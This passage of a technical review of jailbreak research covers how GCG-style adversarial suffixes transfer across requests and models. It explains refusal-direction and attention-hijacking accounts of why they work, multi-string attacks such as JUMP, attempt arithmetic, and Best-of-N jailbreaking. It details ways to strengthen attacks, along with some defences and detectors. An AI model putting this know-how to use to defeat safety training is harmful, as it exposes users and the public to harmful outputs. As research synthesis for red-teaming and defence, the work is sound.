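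A string that fails on the request it was made for can still work on others, so it shouldn't be discarded for that failure alone. On Llama-2, the best such string worked on 44% of the requests. On Llama-3, the best one worked on 18%, compared with 6% for the best string that had succeeded on its own request. However, very few strings had succeeded on Llama-3, so that group was much smaller.

### How common universal strings are

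One excellent string among 50 is little evidence of how well the rest work. Huang and colleagues report that under 10% of strings are highly universal. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, measured the full range of universality on a larger scale. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes on Gemma-2-2B, each for a single AdvBench request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests, which gave nearly 900,000 prompts. A trained classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was, and a score of at least 0.65 counted as a success.

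Most of the suffixes transferred a little, working on more than 2% of the requests, and the few strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. Even those fell some way short of the best strings in Huang and colleagues' test, although Ben-Tov and colleagues had 24 times as many to choose from. But they also used a different model, more varied requests and probably a stricter threshold.

The average depends heavily on the model. The table also includes a figure from Ball and colleagues, who made 100 strings for each of 20 requests that Llama-3.2-1B refuses on their own. They paired every string with all 20 requests, and 552 of the 40,000 pairs jailbroke the model.

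| Model | Average success of single-request strings | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | Ben-Tov and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.2% | Ben-Tov and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | Ben-Tov and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.4% | Ball and colleagues |

Ball and colleagues also found that the outcome depends on the request as well as the string. For some requests, many different strings work, while for others nearly all of them fail. A string's measured universality therefore depends on how many easy requests the test set contains.

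These results bear on the last section's question of whether an attacker should pool prompts at all. Optimising one string on ten requests takes about as much computation as ten separate searches on one request each. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same ten requests and repeated the comparison three times. At least one of the ten single-request strings was more universal than the pooled string in all three repeats on Qwen2.5, in two on Llama-3.1, and in none on Gemma 2. On Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, about a third of the single-request strings were more universal than the pooled one.

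Three repeats on three small models are too few to settle which method is better, but they show that making several strings and keeping the best is a serious and simpler alternative to pooling. They also help explain a puzzling result from Zou and colleagues, in which a pooled suffix did better on Llama 2 than suffixes made separately for each request. Some of the separate suffixes may have been as universal as the pooled one, but Zou and colleagues tried each only on the request it was made for, so they would not have noticed.

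### Transfer after ten steps of search

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) report more recent measurements in *AnchorRep*, a paper mainly about a defence. They took 15 GCG suffixes, each made for one request, from attacks on five different models, and tried them on 29 other requests on an undefended Mistral-7B. The suffixes worked 51.3% of the time on average, which is much higher than any average in the table above.

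The subject of the original request made little difference. Strings made for requests about cybercrime succeeded on 48% of other cybercrime requests but on 79% of requests about other illegal acts. Average success rates were similar for strings from all five subjects, ranging from 41% to 56%. Individual comparisons are uncertain because the 435 attempts covered 30 combinations of subjects, about 15 attempts each. The overall pattern fits Ball and colleagues' finding that similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicts whether a string transfers between them.

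Wertheizer and colleagues also report that strings that did worse on their own request transferred better to others. Those with a loss of 1.5 or more on their own request, which would normally be counted as failures in GCG, worked on 71.3% of other requests, compared with 46.3% for strings with a lower loss. The researchers suggest that a long search overfits the string to its one prompt, while an unfinished search produces a cruder string that works on more prompts.

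The evidence for this is thin. The two groups' rates are consistent with the overall 51.3% only if the high-loss group contained three of the 15 strings. One of the three, made for a request about attacking databases, worked on 93.1% of the other requests. The other two average about 60%. The strings also came from different models and requests, so the loss may not explain why the high-loss group did better.

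A second experiment varied the length of the search directly. The researchers made strings for ten requests on Mistral-7B, stopped the search at six different points, and tried the results on eight other requests:

| Search steps | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2.94 | 2.40 | 1.88 | 1.55 | 1.38 | 1.06 |
| Success on other requests | 30.0% | 31.2% | 32.5% | 35.0% | 33.8% | 36.2% |

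Transfer rises slightly as the loss falls. This is the opposite of the trend in Wertheizer and colleagues' first result, though they see the two as consistent. The rise could be chance, since each rate comes from 80 attempts and the first and last differ by five successes. At most, the experiment shows that a longer search neither helped transfer much nor hurt it.

The 30% after ten steps is the more striking number because ten steps take only seconds, which would mean an attacker needs very little computing power. But the reported experiments include no control without a string. Mistral-7B may comply with some of these requests on their own, or with any meaningless text added after them. Without subtracting those cases, we can't tell how much of the 30%, or of the 51.3%, comes from the search.

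On other models, strings made for one request rarely worked on other requests, with success rates of 5.3% on Qwen-1.5-14B and under 1% on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B. Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that universality across prompts results from weak safety training and is not a basic property of language models. Huang and colleagues' results on Llama-2 are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Llama-2 had thorough safety training and resisted most strings made on other models, yet one string made for a single request worked on 88% of requests.

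### The case that transfer is unreliable

The sharpest challenge to the idea of universal strings is *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024). The paper calls an adversarial string a "trigger", and calls it "universal" if it is made on one model and works on others, which this report calls cross-model transfer. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), has a more exact title and makes a milder claim, that transfer is not consistent.

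They measured the change that a string makes:

$$\Delta\text{ASR}=\max\big(0,\ \text{ASR with the string}-\text{ASR without it}\big)$$

If a model complies with 30% of plain requests and 36% of the same requests with a string attached, the ΔASR is 6 points. The Mistral experiments lack this comparison with plain requests. Replacing negative values with zero raises the averages slightly, which makes the low results below more convincing.

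Meade and colleagues optimised three strings on each of the groups of models that Zou and colleagues had found to give good transfer. Each string was optimised on 25 requests, so these pooled strings should have had an advantage over the single-request strings above. When tested on 13 open models, some transferred to models such as MPT-7B and Koala-7B, but the average ΔASR was close to zero on six others, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. Strings did not even transfer reliably between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Strings optimised directly on the larger version had an average ΔASR of only 4 points on that model, with up to 24 hours of search.

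Those six resistant models were all trained with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse replies. The more vulnerable models had only learned to imitate example replies. Several of the vulnerable models refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the resistant ones, but after 100 steps of GCG their ΔASR was at least 40 points, while that of Llama-2-7B and Starling was still zero. A model's refusals on ordinary tests are therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to an optimised string.

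It is less clear that preference optimisation is what protects the six models. In the only like-for-like comparison, Meade and colleagues trained one small model in both ways on the same data, and the two versions were about equally easy to attack. They suspect that the model was too small or the data too limited.

The paper best known for denying universality nonetheless found that strings transferred strongly to new requests wherever they worked at all. On four models without preference optimisation, strings optimised on 25 requests worked even better on 25 others. They also worked on three other test sets, including one on controversial topics and one on hate speech. The effect was weaker on a fourth set, drawn from a collection of harmful questions.

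Meade and colleagues also repeated the BEAST attack and got much lower success rates than Sadasivan and colleagues. Across three strings, success on held-out requests averaged 35.8% on Vicuna-7B (standard deviation 23.8 points), compared with 84.4% in the original experiment, and 11.7% on Vicuna-13B, compared with 68.1%. The original experiment's more lenient scoring may explain part of the difference. The rest is probably variation between strings, which can't be detected by testing only one.

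### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement over whether strings are universal comes from the choice of models, because strings transfer far more readily to models like Vicuna than to models like Llama-2. When Meade and colleagues closely copied Zou and colleagues' set-up, including its phrase matching and its reporting of the best of three strings, they got similar results on the models that both teams had tested. The strings still failed on Llama-2-7B, for which Zou and colleagues had not reported transfer. In Huang and colleagues' data, even the best of 50 strings from each of the other four models worked on at most 4% of requests on Llama-2 and 2% on Llama-3, while the best Llama-3 string worked on 94% of requests on Vicuna.

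The number of strings matters almost as much. If one string in ten is highly universal, a set of three contains at least one of them only 27% of the time, while a set of 50 almost always does. Averaging over the set then hides any that turn up. Meade and colleagues asked what a researcher should expect from a typical run of GCG, which is a fair way to judge the method's reliability. Huang and colleagues' question, what an attacker can get by running it many times, is better for judging how safe a model is, because an attacker needs only one good string and can reuse it.

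The choice of judge matters less in these papers than in the comparisons of phrase matching with judge models, because their main tests all used trained classifiers or judge models. Some of the classifiers can still count irrelevant replies as successes. Meade and colleagues point out that theirs checks only whether a reply is harmful, so it would count an offensive answer unrelated to the request. Such errors matter most when success rates are low. Wertheizer and colleagues checked the automatic verdicts by hand in their main experiment, which tested 2,000 strings made on 20 models. The check lowered the success rate from 2.5% to 1.5% on Llama-3 and from 4.8% to 2.9% on Vicuna, but only from 36.6% to 36.0% on Mistral. A reported rate of 1% or 2% could therefore be mostly error. System prompts can have a larger effect than the judge. When Huang and colleagues removed the system prompt, the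 success rate of another attack, AutoDAN, rose from 0% to 32%.

Success rates are also low when researchers reuse published strings instead of making new ones. In one comparison of jailbreak methods, published GCG suffixes worked on only about 3% of requests on Vicuna-13B. When the researchers optimised new suffixes for that model and each prompt, GCG performed about as well as other effective jailbreaks. A reused string has to transfer to a new model, a new request and often a different chat template at once, so its failure is weak evidence of how well a new string would work. Benchmarks that attack every model with the same published suffixes will tend to make models look safer than they are.

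None of this explains the results on Vicuna. Wertheizer and colleagues found that GCG strings worked on 86% of the requests they were made for, but on under 1% of others. If the team used the same 15 strings and 29 requests as on Mistral, at most four of 435 attempts succeeded. Yet Huang and colleagues found a string made for one request that worked on 80% of requests on Vicuna, and Zou and colleagues' pooled string worked on 98%. Most of the 15 strings probably came from other models, which would lower the average, but three good strings made on Vicuna would have raised it well above 1%. The teams may have used different versions of the model or different chat templates, and only a test that holds these fixed could find the cause.

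## What a transferable string does inside the model

Depending on its random start, GCG can produce a string that works on most of a test set or one that works on almost none of it. Success rates alone can't explain this difference, so Ball et al. and Ben-Tov et al. compared how strong and weak strings affect a model's internal activations.

### The refusal direction

A language model processes its prompt in a stack of layers. In each layer, it computes an activation, a long list of numbers, for every token. Part of the computation handles each token separately. The other part, attention, adds information to a token's activation from earlier tokens but not later ones. The model predicts the first token of its answer from the activation at the last position in the prompt. In a chat prompt, the last few positions hold the closing tokens of the chat template, not the user's words, so the request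 can influence that prediction only through the information attention carries forward.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in this space of activations largely controls refusal. Ball and colleagues use the same definition. They run the model on $n$ harmful and $m$ harmless prompts, record the activation $a$ at the final token in layer $\ell$, and subtract one average from the other:

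$$v^{\ell}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a^{\ell}_{\text{harmful},i}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}a^{\ell}_{\text{harmless},j}$$

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they chose the direction from the layer where it had the most effect on the model's behaviour. Erasing the part of the activations along this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones.

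If the model's decision to refuse depends on one number, the size of the activation along $v$, a string could transfer by lowering that number on many prompts. Suppose a model refuses whenever the number is above 3, and three harmful requests score 4, 5 and 8. A suffix that lowers every score by 3 leaves 1, 2 and 5, so it jailbreaks the first two requests, whatever they are about, and fails on the third.

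*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) links this concentration of refusal to repetitive safety training examples. In a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the changes that training made to produce the first token of a refusal accounted for the refusal direction. When refusals nearly always start with the same words, those changes are concentrated in a few directions. Fine-tuning on refusals with more varied openings spread the changes out and made refusal harder to remove by editing the activations. This is a case study of one small model, but it suggests that the shared weakness comes partly from how developers word refusals.

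### What predicts whether a suffix transfers

Ball and colleagues ran GCG 100 times, with different random seeds, on each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. This gave 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. Pairing every suffix with the 99 requests it was not made for gave 990,000 pairs per model. For each pair they recorded whether the attack worked and calculated three quantities:

$$s_i=\langle a_i,v\rangle,\qquad \Delta_{ij}=\langle a_i,v\rangle-\langle a_{ij},v\rangle,\qquad \delta_{ij}=\big\|\big(a_{ij}-p(a_{ij})\big)-\big(a_i-p(a_i)\big)\big\|$$

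Here $a_i$ is the activation for request $i$ alone, $a_{ij}$ is the activation for request $i$ followed by suffix $j$, and $p(a)$ is the part of activation $a$ along the refusal direction. The angle brackets denote the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries.

The refusal connectivity $s_i$ measures how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction. The suffix push $\Delta_{ij}$ is how far the suffix reduces that value. The orthogonal shift $\delta_{ij}$ is how far the suffix moves the activation perpendicular to the refusal direction. In a toy model with two-number activations and refusal direction $v = (1, 0)$, if a suffix moves a request's activation from (5, 1) to (2, 5), the connectivity is 5, the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

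The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each quantity changes the odds of success while the others stay fixed. It also allowed for some requests being easier and some suffixes stronger overall. Each coefficient gives the effect of an increase of one standard deviation:

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
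| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

The coefficient of 3.05 means that on Qwen, a push one standard deviation above average multiplies the odds of success by about 21. For a typical request and suffix, that raises the fitted chance of success from about 3% to 39%. On Llama 3.2, a push one standard deviation above average raises it only from 0.14% to 0.41%.

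A strong push against refusal helps the attack succeed on every model, and high refusal connectivity hurts it on the three where connectivity has a significant effect. We would expect this if success depends on how much of the refusal signal remains after the suffix, because that amount is the connectivity minus the push. The orthogonal shift seems to matter much less. On its own it predicted success on all four models, but once the regression includes the push, its effect shrinks on Qwen and Llama 3.2 and turns negative on the other two. Suffixes that move the activations a long way probably also tend to push hard against refusal.

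In a separate regression, similarity of meaning between two requests explained at most 4.8% of the variation in whether a suffix made for one worked on the other, and under 1% when a separate language-embedding model measured the similarity. This fits the idea of a shared refusal direction, since a suffix that weakens refusal doesn't need to match the request's topic. A shared refusal direction may also help explain why strings made on one prompt almost never worked on others in POUGH's goal-hijacking tests, where the users' questions were innocent and there was no refusal to weaken.

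These are correlations, so Ball and colleagues also tried changing the quantities deliberately. They had Vicuna reword each request in ten ways. Versions with lower refusal connectivity were only slightly easier to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Connectivity therefore explained at most about 3% of the variation in how easy the rewordings were to jailbreak.

They then added a reward for suffix push to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 and tried it at six strengths. The best strength raised success from 1.38% to 2.14% of 40,000 pairs, while the two highest did worse than ordinary GCG. A reward for orthogonal shift, also at the best of six strengths, raised success from 1.45% to 2.65%, a difference of only 24 successes in 2,000 pairs.

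The effects were therefore small in absolute terms, though this was also the model on which the three quantities explained least. Huang, Shah and colleagues' refusal-direction penalty had a much larger effect on Llama-3. Weakening the refusal signal can matter a great deal, but the gain from targeting it in a search seems to depend on the model and the exact form of the penalty.

### Tracing the suffix's influence

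Ball and colleagues' measurements show the change at the end of the prompt but not how the suffix causes it. Ben-Tov and colleagues studied that process using the 1,200 suffixes from their universality test. They ran only 300 searches and took the remaining suffixes from intermediate steps, so the 1,200 are not independent. Most of their analysis uses Gemma-2-2B.

Their first experiment, attention knockout, blocks one route through the model at a time:

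1. Take a prompt on which a suffix succeeds.
2. Pick a later stretch of text, such as the closing template tokens or the opening of the answer. In every layer, stop attention from carrying anything to it directly from the suffix.
3. Generate the answer again and check whether the jailbreak still works.

Across 1,000 successful jailbreaks, blocking the route from the suffix to the template tokens made nearly all of them fail. Blocking other routes only occasionally made a jailbreak fail.

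GCG searches for strings that produce a compliant opening such as "Sure", but the suffixes it finds must do more than that. When the researchers wrote the compliant opening into the answer themselves, blocking the same route still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks for most suffixes. Blocking therefore doesn't work only by keeping the model from writing "Sure". The researchers also found that a prewritten compliant opening is more effective with a GCG suffix than on its own.

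Knockout shows that the route is necessary. The second experiment, patching, tests whether restoring the attention output at the template tokens is enough to make an attack work. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 300 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair had the same harmful instruction, but one had a suffix that succeeded and the other had a suffix that failed. They recorded what attention added at the template tokens in the successful run, then inserted those values at the same positions in the failed run. They changed nothing else, including the failed suffix. The model usually complied, and it did so slightly more often when they extended the patch to the first few tokens of the answer.

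Most of the suffix's effect therefore passes through a few tokens that the attacker did not write. However, the patch copies everything attention added at those tokens, including the instruction's contribution, so it shows where the jailbreak happens but not whether the suffix works by adding something or by reducing what the instruction adds.

### The dominance score

To separate the two contributions, Ben-Tov and colleagues used the fact that the output of attention is a sum. At the last position in a given layer, each earlier token $i$ contributes a vector $Y_i$, and the total is $Y$. The dominance score of a group of tokens $T$, such as the suffix, is the share of that total which the group supplies:

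$$D_T=\frac{\big\langle \sum_{i\in T}Y_i,\;Y\big\rangle}{\|Y\|^{2}}$$

For example, suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the instruction (0, 1) and the template (1, 0). The total is (4, 2), whose squared length is 20. The suffix scores (3×4 + 1×2)/20 = 0.7, the instruction 0.1 and the template 0.2. The scores always add up to 1, but a group has a negative score if its contribution points away from the total.

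The researchers compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of text of similar length: random words or characters, trivia, style instructions, a forceful demand to begin with a greeting, and a handwritten jailbreak. The GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the others, averaged over the upper half of the layers. In successful attacks, the instruction contributed much less than usual. On one request, the instruction's influence began to fade after about the seventh layer, and the suffix supplied most of the total from the fifteenth layer on. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

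They then tested whether more universal suffixes hijack more strongly. For each of 350 suffixes, they averaged the dominance score over several harmful instructions and compared it with the suffix's success rate on the full set. The rank correlation was strongest in layer 20, at 0.55. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 100 suffixes, it reached 0.62 in layer 21. A correlation of 1 would mean that the dominance and universality rankings matched exactly, so much of the variation remains unexplained. However, the most universal suffixes all had very high dominance scores. The relationship also held among prompts that the model refused, so high dominance is unlikely to be just a side effect of a successful jailbreak.

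Two interventions provide stronger evidence that the link is causal. In the first, the researchers added a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention from the template tokens to the suffix, while still optimising on only one instruction. In the second, they weakened the hijacking while the model was running. They cut the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the template tokens, reducing each to a tenth of its strength. This does not require knowing where the suffix starts or whether there is one.

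| | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average universality with ordinary GCG | 11.2% | 35.1% | 2.1% |
| Average universality with the attention term | 20.9% | 38.6% | 9.5% |
| Attack success before weakening the links | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Attack success after weakening the links | 9.3% | 16.3% | 23.7% |

The attack success rates start at 60% because the researchers chose each model's 1,500 test prompts to give that rate. Weakening the links at least halved success on every model and lowered scores on two standard tests of usefulness and knowledge by at most about two percentage points. The suffixes came from searches against the unprotected models, so the results are little evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who knows about it and searches for a suffix that avoids it.

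Ben-Tov and colleagues found in the same data that hijacking builds up as the search goes on. If hijacking is what makes a string universal, stopping early should usually produce a less universal one. This bears on the suggestion by Wertheizer and colleagues that strings from unfinished searches transfer better.

### How the two explanations fit together

The two sets of results probably describe the same event. Normally, information from the harmful request activates the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. Each part of the attention mechanism divides a fixed total of attention among the earlier tokens, so if a suffix takes 80%, at most 20% is left for the request. The request then activates the refusal direction less, and the model is less likely to refuse. Ben-Tov and colleagues' score measures how much the suffix crowds out the request, and Ball and colleagues' suffix push measures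 how much the activation along the refusal direction falls.

This is still an inference. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much the suffix contributes, but left for future research how that relates to earlier work on directions. A suffix might also contribute something that opposes refusal, which would lower the signal even if the request's own contribution stayed the same.

There is some evidence that this happens too. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, examined the attention heads of Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B, which are the parallel units that make up attention in each layer. They compared refused requests with the same requests disguised by successful attacks, which used GCG and several other methods. About 20 heads in each model, mostly in the earliest layers, carried the refusal signal for the plain request but lost it under attack. The loss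 came from negative contributions by the attack text, while the words of the request had much the same effect on these heads as on heads that stayed active.

Yin and colleagues then imitated the attack by subtracting the refusal signal from the affected heads. Changing eight of them made Llama-3-8B comply with 95% of the requests it had refused, and Llama-2-7B with about 82%. Changing around 20 randomly chosen heads led to compliance rates of only 4% and 10%. The random heads are a fairly weak comparison, because most heads carry little information about harm. The experiment shows that suppressing a few heads is enough for a jailbreak, but Yin and colleagues do not claim that real attacks work only this way.

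Successful attacks also leave much of the model's internal response to harmful content in place. In the middle layers, the average strength of refusal-related activity under attack was still 56% of its normal level in Llama-2-7B and 72% in Llama-3-8B. We would expect this with a suffix, because attention only carries information forward, so a suffix cannot change the activations of the request before it (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*).

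To find where refusal begins, Hu and colleagues used 40 pairs of prompts that differed in one key word, such as "bomb" and "cake". They copied single activations from the harmful prompt into the harmless one and checked whether the model refused. Copying had the strongest effect in the intermediate layers, just after the harmful word. The effect faded at later positions, then partly recovered at the last one. A detector that reads the earlier positions can therefore find evidence of harm even when a suffix has suppressed it at the end.

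Other work supports this separation between recognising harm and refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which harmfulness and refusal had separate directions at different positions in the prompt. A jailbroken model could still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

### Prefixes, other jailbreaks and other refusals

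The crowding-out explanation works less well when the adversarial string comes before the request. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) used GCG to make both prefixes and suffixes for 100 AdvBench requests. Neither position was consistently better across five models. On Qwen2.5-7B, prefixes succeeded on 60% of requests and suffixes on 45%, but on Mistral-7B, prefixes succeeded on 71% and suffixes on 94%.

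When a prefix succeeded on Llama 2, attention in most layers stayed mainly on the request, although the early layers attended more to the prefix. Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the answer's tokens, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues studied the template tokens before the answer and measured contributions as well as attention, so the results do not directly contradict each other. Because a prefix comes before the request, it can change the request's activations, which a suffix cannot do. It may therefore not need to compete with the request for attention later.

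Other types of jailbreak appear to work differently again. *HARC* (2026) compares three of them using separate harmfulness and refusal directions:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, a role-play persona | stays intact | falls |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request | turns negative | rises |
| CodeAttack, which puts the request into code | falls | falls |

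A successful PAIR attack can activate the refusal direction more strongly, the opposite of what an adversarial suffix does. With DAN and PAIR, both signals came back strongly after the model had started answering, too late to change what it wrote. The GCG results don't explain jailbreaks in general.

A single refusal direction is also a simplification. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated a separate direction for each of 11 types of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests the model cannot carry out and of questions with missing information. Many of the directions differed substantially, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean identical. Yet adding any of them to a model's activations had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests. The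 choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals.

The reverse test is more relevant to adversarial strings. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Safety refusals therefore share enough of their internal mechanism for one string to weaken many of them. Developers might be able to change that by training a model to refuse through several directions. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), a version of Llama-3-8B trained this way kept some of those directions active under jailbreaks that weakened others.

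### Larger models and reasoning models

The largest model Ball and colleagues studied has 13 billion parameters, and the largest Ben-Tov and colleagues studied has eight billion, so it is uncertain how well either explanation applies to much larger systems. Yin and colleagues made a preliminary check on Llama-3-70B, but too few attacks succeeded for them to treat it as more than supplementary evidence. They have better evidence that signs of harm survive attacks on the medium-sized Gemma-27B. On one set of adversarial prompts, a detector reading the model's activations scored 0.966 out of 1 at identifying harmful requests, while the model's own refusals scored 0.415.

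A string made on a small model may not trigger the same mechanism in a larger one, even if both models share it. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), a single suffix optimised to steer Gemma-2-2B away from refusal jailbroke the model on 45.5% of the 22 training prompts and 31.8% of 22 new prompts from other categories. The suffix worked on none of the training prompts when tested on the larger Gemma-2-9B. This is a small test of one suffix, but it is consistent with the difficulty Meade and colleagues had transferring strings between two sizes of Llama 2.

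Reasoning models raise a different problem, because they write a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate reasoning, before they answer. The end of the user's prompt is then no longer next to the final answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested how much the refusal direction still controls in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. (They are a different team from the one behind *Guiding not Forcing*.) They chose 100 harmful requests that the model always refused, then steered it by shifting its activations away from refusal. The results depended on what they did with the chain of thought:

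| Steering | Chain of thought | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Off | original | 0% |
| On | original, kept fixed | 39% |
| On | removed | 70% |
| On | written again under steering | 94% |
| Off | copied from a steered run | 48% |

The reasoning the model had originally written before refusing partly counteracted the steering. Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on both the activations and the reasoning text, and that this makes such models more robust to attacks on the activations alone. The second conclusion seems too strong, because keeping the original reasoning fixed is artificial, and the model complied almost every time when it could reason freely under steering.

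The experiment edited the activations directly at every token, which a user's string cannot do. A suffix acts less directly and may have to influence a long passage of reasoning before it can change the answer. The last row of the table suggests this is possible, since reasoning written under steering was enough to make the model comply with nearly half of the requests after the steering stopped.

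## Using many strings: coverage, repeated attempts and learned generators

Even a suffix that strongly suppresses refusal fails on some requests, and a different suffix may work on those. An attacker with several suffixes needs only one of them to work on each request, which is much easier than finding a single suffix that works on every request.

### Dividing the prompts among several strings

The pooled loss rewards a string for doing reasonably well on every prompt. Hsu, Su and Chen (2025), in *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts*, look for a set of strings $Q$ instead, and count only the best string in the set for each prompt:

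$$\min_{Q}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m}\ \min_{s\in Q}\ \mathcal{L}(x_j\oplus s)$$

The method is called JUMP. The problem resembles choosing sites for delivery depots. A single depot has to be somewhere central, which may be far from every town, but a firm with several depots can put one near each cluster of towns and supply each town from the nearest.

In this invented example, three candidate strings have the following losses on four prompts:

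| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| String B | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6.3 |
| String C | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 4.0 |

A search for one string picks C, which gives each compliant opening a probability of 33% to 41%. A search for two strings picks A and B, the two that perform worst when used alone. Together they bring the total down to 0.6, and for every prompt, at least one of them makes the compliant opening at least 82% probable.

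JUMP's search follows this objective only loosely. It extends the gradient-free search BEAST, but keeps 50 strings and gives each one a random batch of 20 training requests. At each step it picks six strings, has a language model propose 50 next tokens for each, and keeps the token that gives the lowest average loss on that string's own batch. Nothing in these steps rewards a string for covering requests that the other strings miss. Because every batch is a random sample from the same pool, the strings would tend to suit the same typical requests. Any differences in which requests they cover have to come from chance differences in their batches, their starting text and the search.

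JUMP takes the minimum over the set only during the attack. For each new request, it computes the victim model's loss with every string and tries the strings in order, lowest loss first. This requires the probability that the victim assigns to a chosen opening, so in practice it needs white-box access. The success rate for one attempt doesn't measure the universality of any one string, because the first string tried can differ from request to request.

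The strongest version, JUMP++, starts from handwritten role-play templates. These are its results on requests outside the training set, scored by refusal matching and by Llama Guard, a trained classifier:

| Model | Refusal matching, 1 attempt | Refusal matching, 10 attempts | Llama Guard, 1 attempt | Llama Guard, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 15.4% | 55.8% | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.7% | 82.7% | 24.0% | 64.4% |
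| Gemma-7B | 81.7% | 100% | 65.4% | 95.2% |

To test whether a set of strings beats a single one, Hsu and colleagues also used BEAST to make one string for all requests. On Llama-3 it worked on 1.0% of them under both judges. On Llama-2 the result depends on the judge. Under refusal matching, the single string worked on 43.3% of requests, well above the 27.9% that JUMP reached on its first attempt without handwritten templates. Under Llama Guard, the single string worked on 6.7% and JUMP on 26.0%. Llama Guard is probably more accurate here, since refusal matching also counts useless replies as successes. But BEAST's results vary a lot between strings, and this comparison used only one per model.

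Much of the success of JUMP++ also comes from its handwritten templates. When Hsu and colleagues gave the same templates to two competing methods, both did better than with other starting text. The choice of template matters even more when the strings are transferred to a closed model. Strings that JUMP++ developed on Llama-3 from its own templates worked on 2.9% of requests to GPT-4o on the first attempt and 15.4% within ten. Starting from a template published with an older attack, AutoDAN, raised those figures to 62.9% and 82.7%.

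### What extra attempts should achieve

If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

JUMP++ has a $p$ of 15.4% on Llama-2, so the formula gives a success rate of about 81% over ten attempts, but the observed rate was 55.8%. On Llama-3, the formula gives 98%, compared with 82.7% observed.

One reason for the shortfall is that strings from the same search on similar requests will often fail on the same new request. JUMP also tries its most promising string first, so later attempts should on average be weaker. Some requests are also harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success on half the requests and a 1% chance on the other half. The average for one attempt is 15.5%, almost the same as in the Llama-2 experiment. After ten independent attempts, the attacker succeeds on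 97% of the easy requests but only 10% of the hard ones, an average of 53%. Differences in difficulty alone could therefore produce a gap of the observed size, and we cannot separate the three causes using the published averages.

The correct formula takes the average after working out the chance for each prompt:

$$\text{ASR@}k=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big[1-(1-p_j)^k\Big]$$

Whenever the $p_j$ differ, this is lower than the simple formula with the average $p$, and the two move further apart as the attempts begin to exhaust the easy prompts. A test on a more recent model shows the pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that a very strong attack got through 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts of equal difficulty would give 38% after ten, which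 is fairly close, but 99% after 100. (The attacks were prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model processes, but the arithmetic is the same.)

### Random variations of one request

An attacker can also make many attempts without a prepared list of strings, by randomly changing the request itself. The program in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) scrambles letters, changes capitalization and adds small character errors, then sends the result to the model and has a judge grade the reply. It repeats this with new random changes until it gets a harmful answer or has made $N$ attempts. The attack needs only black-box access.

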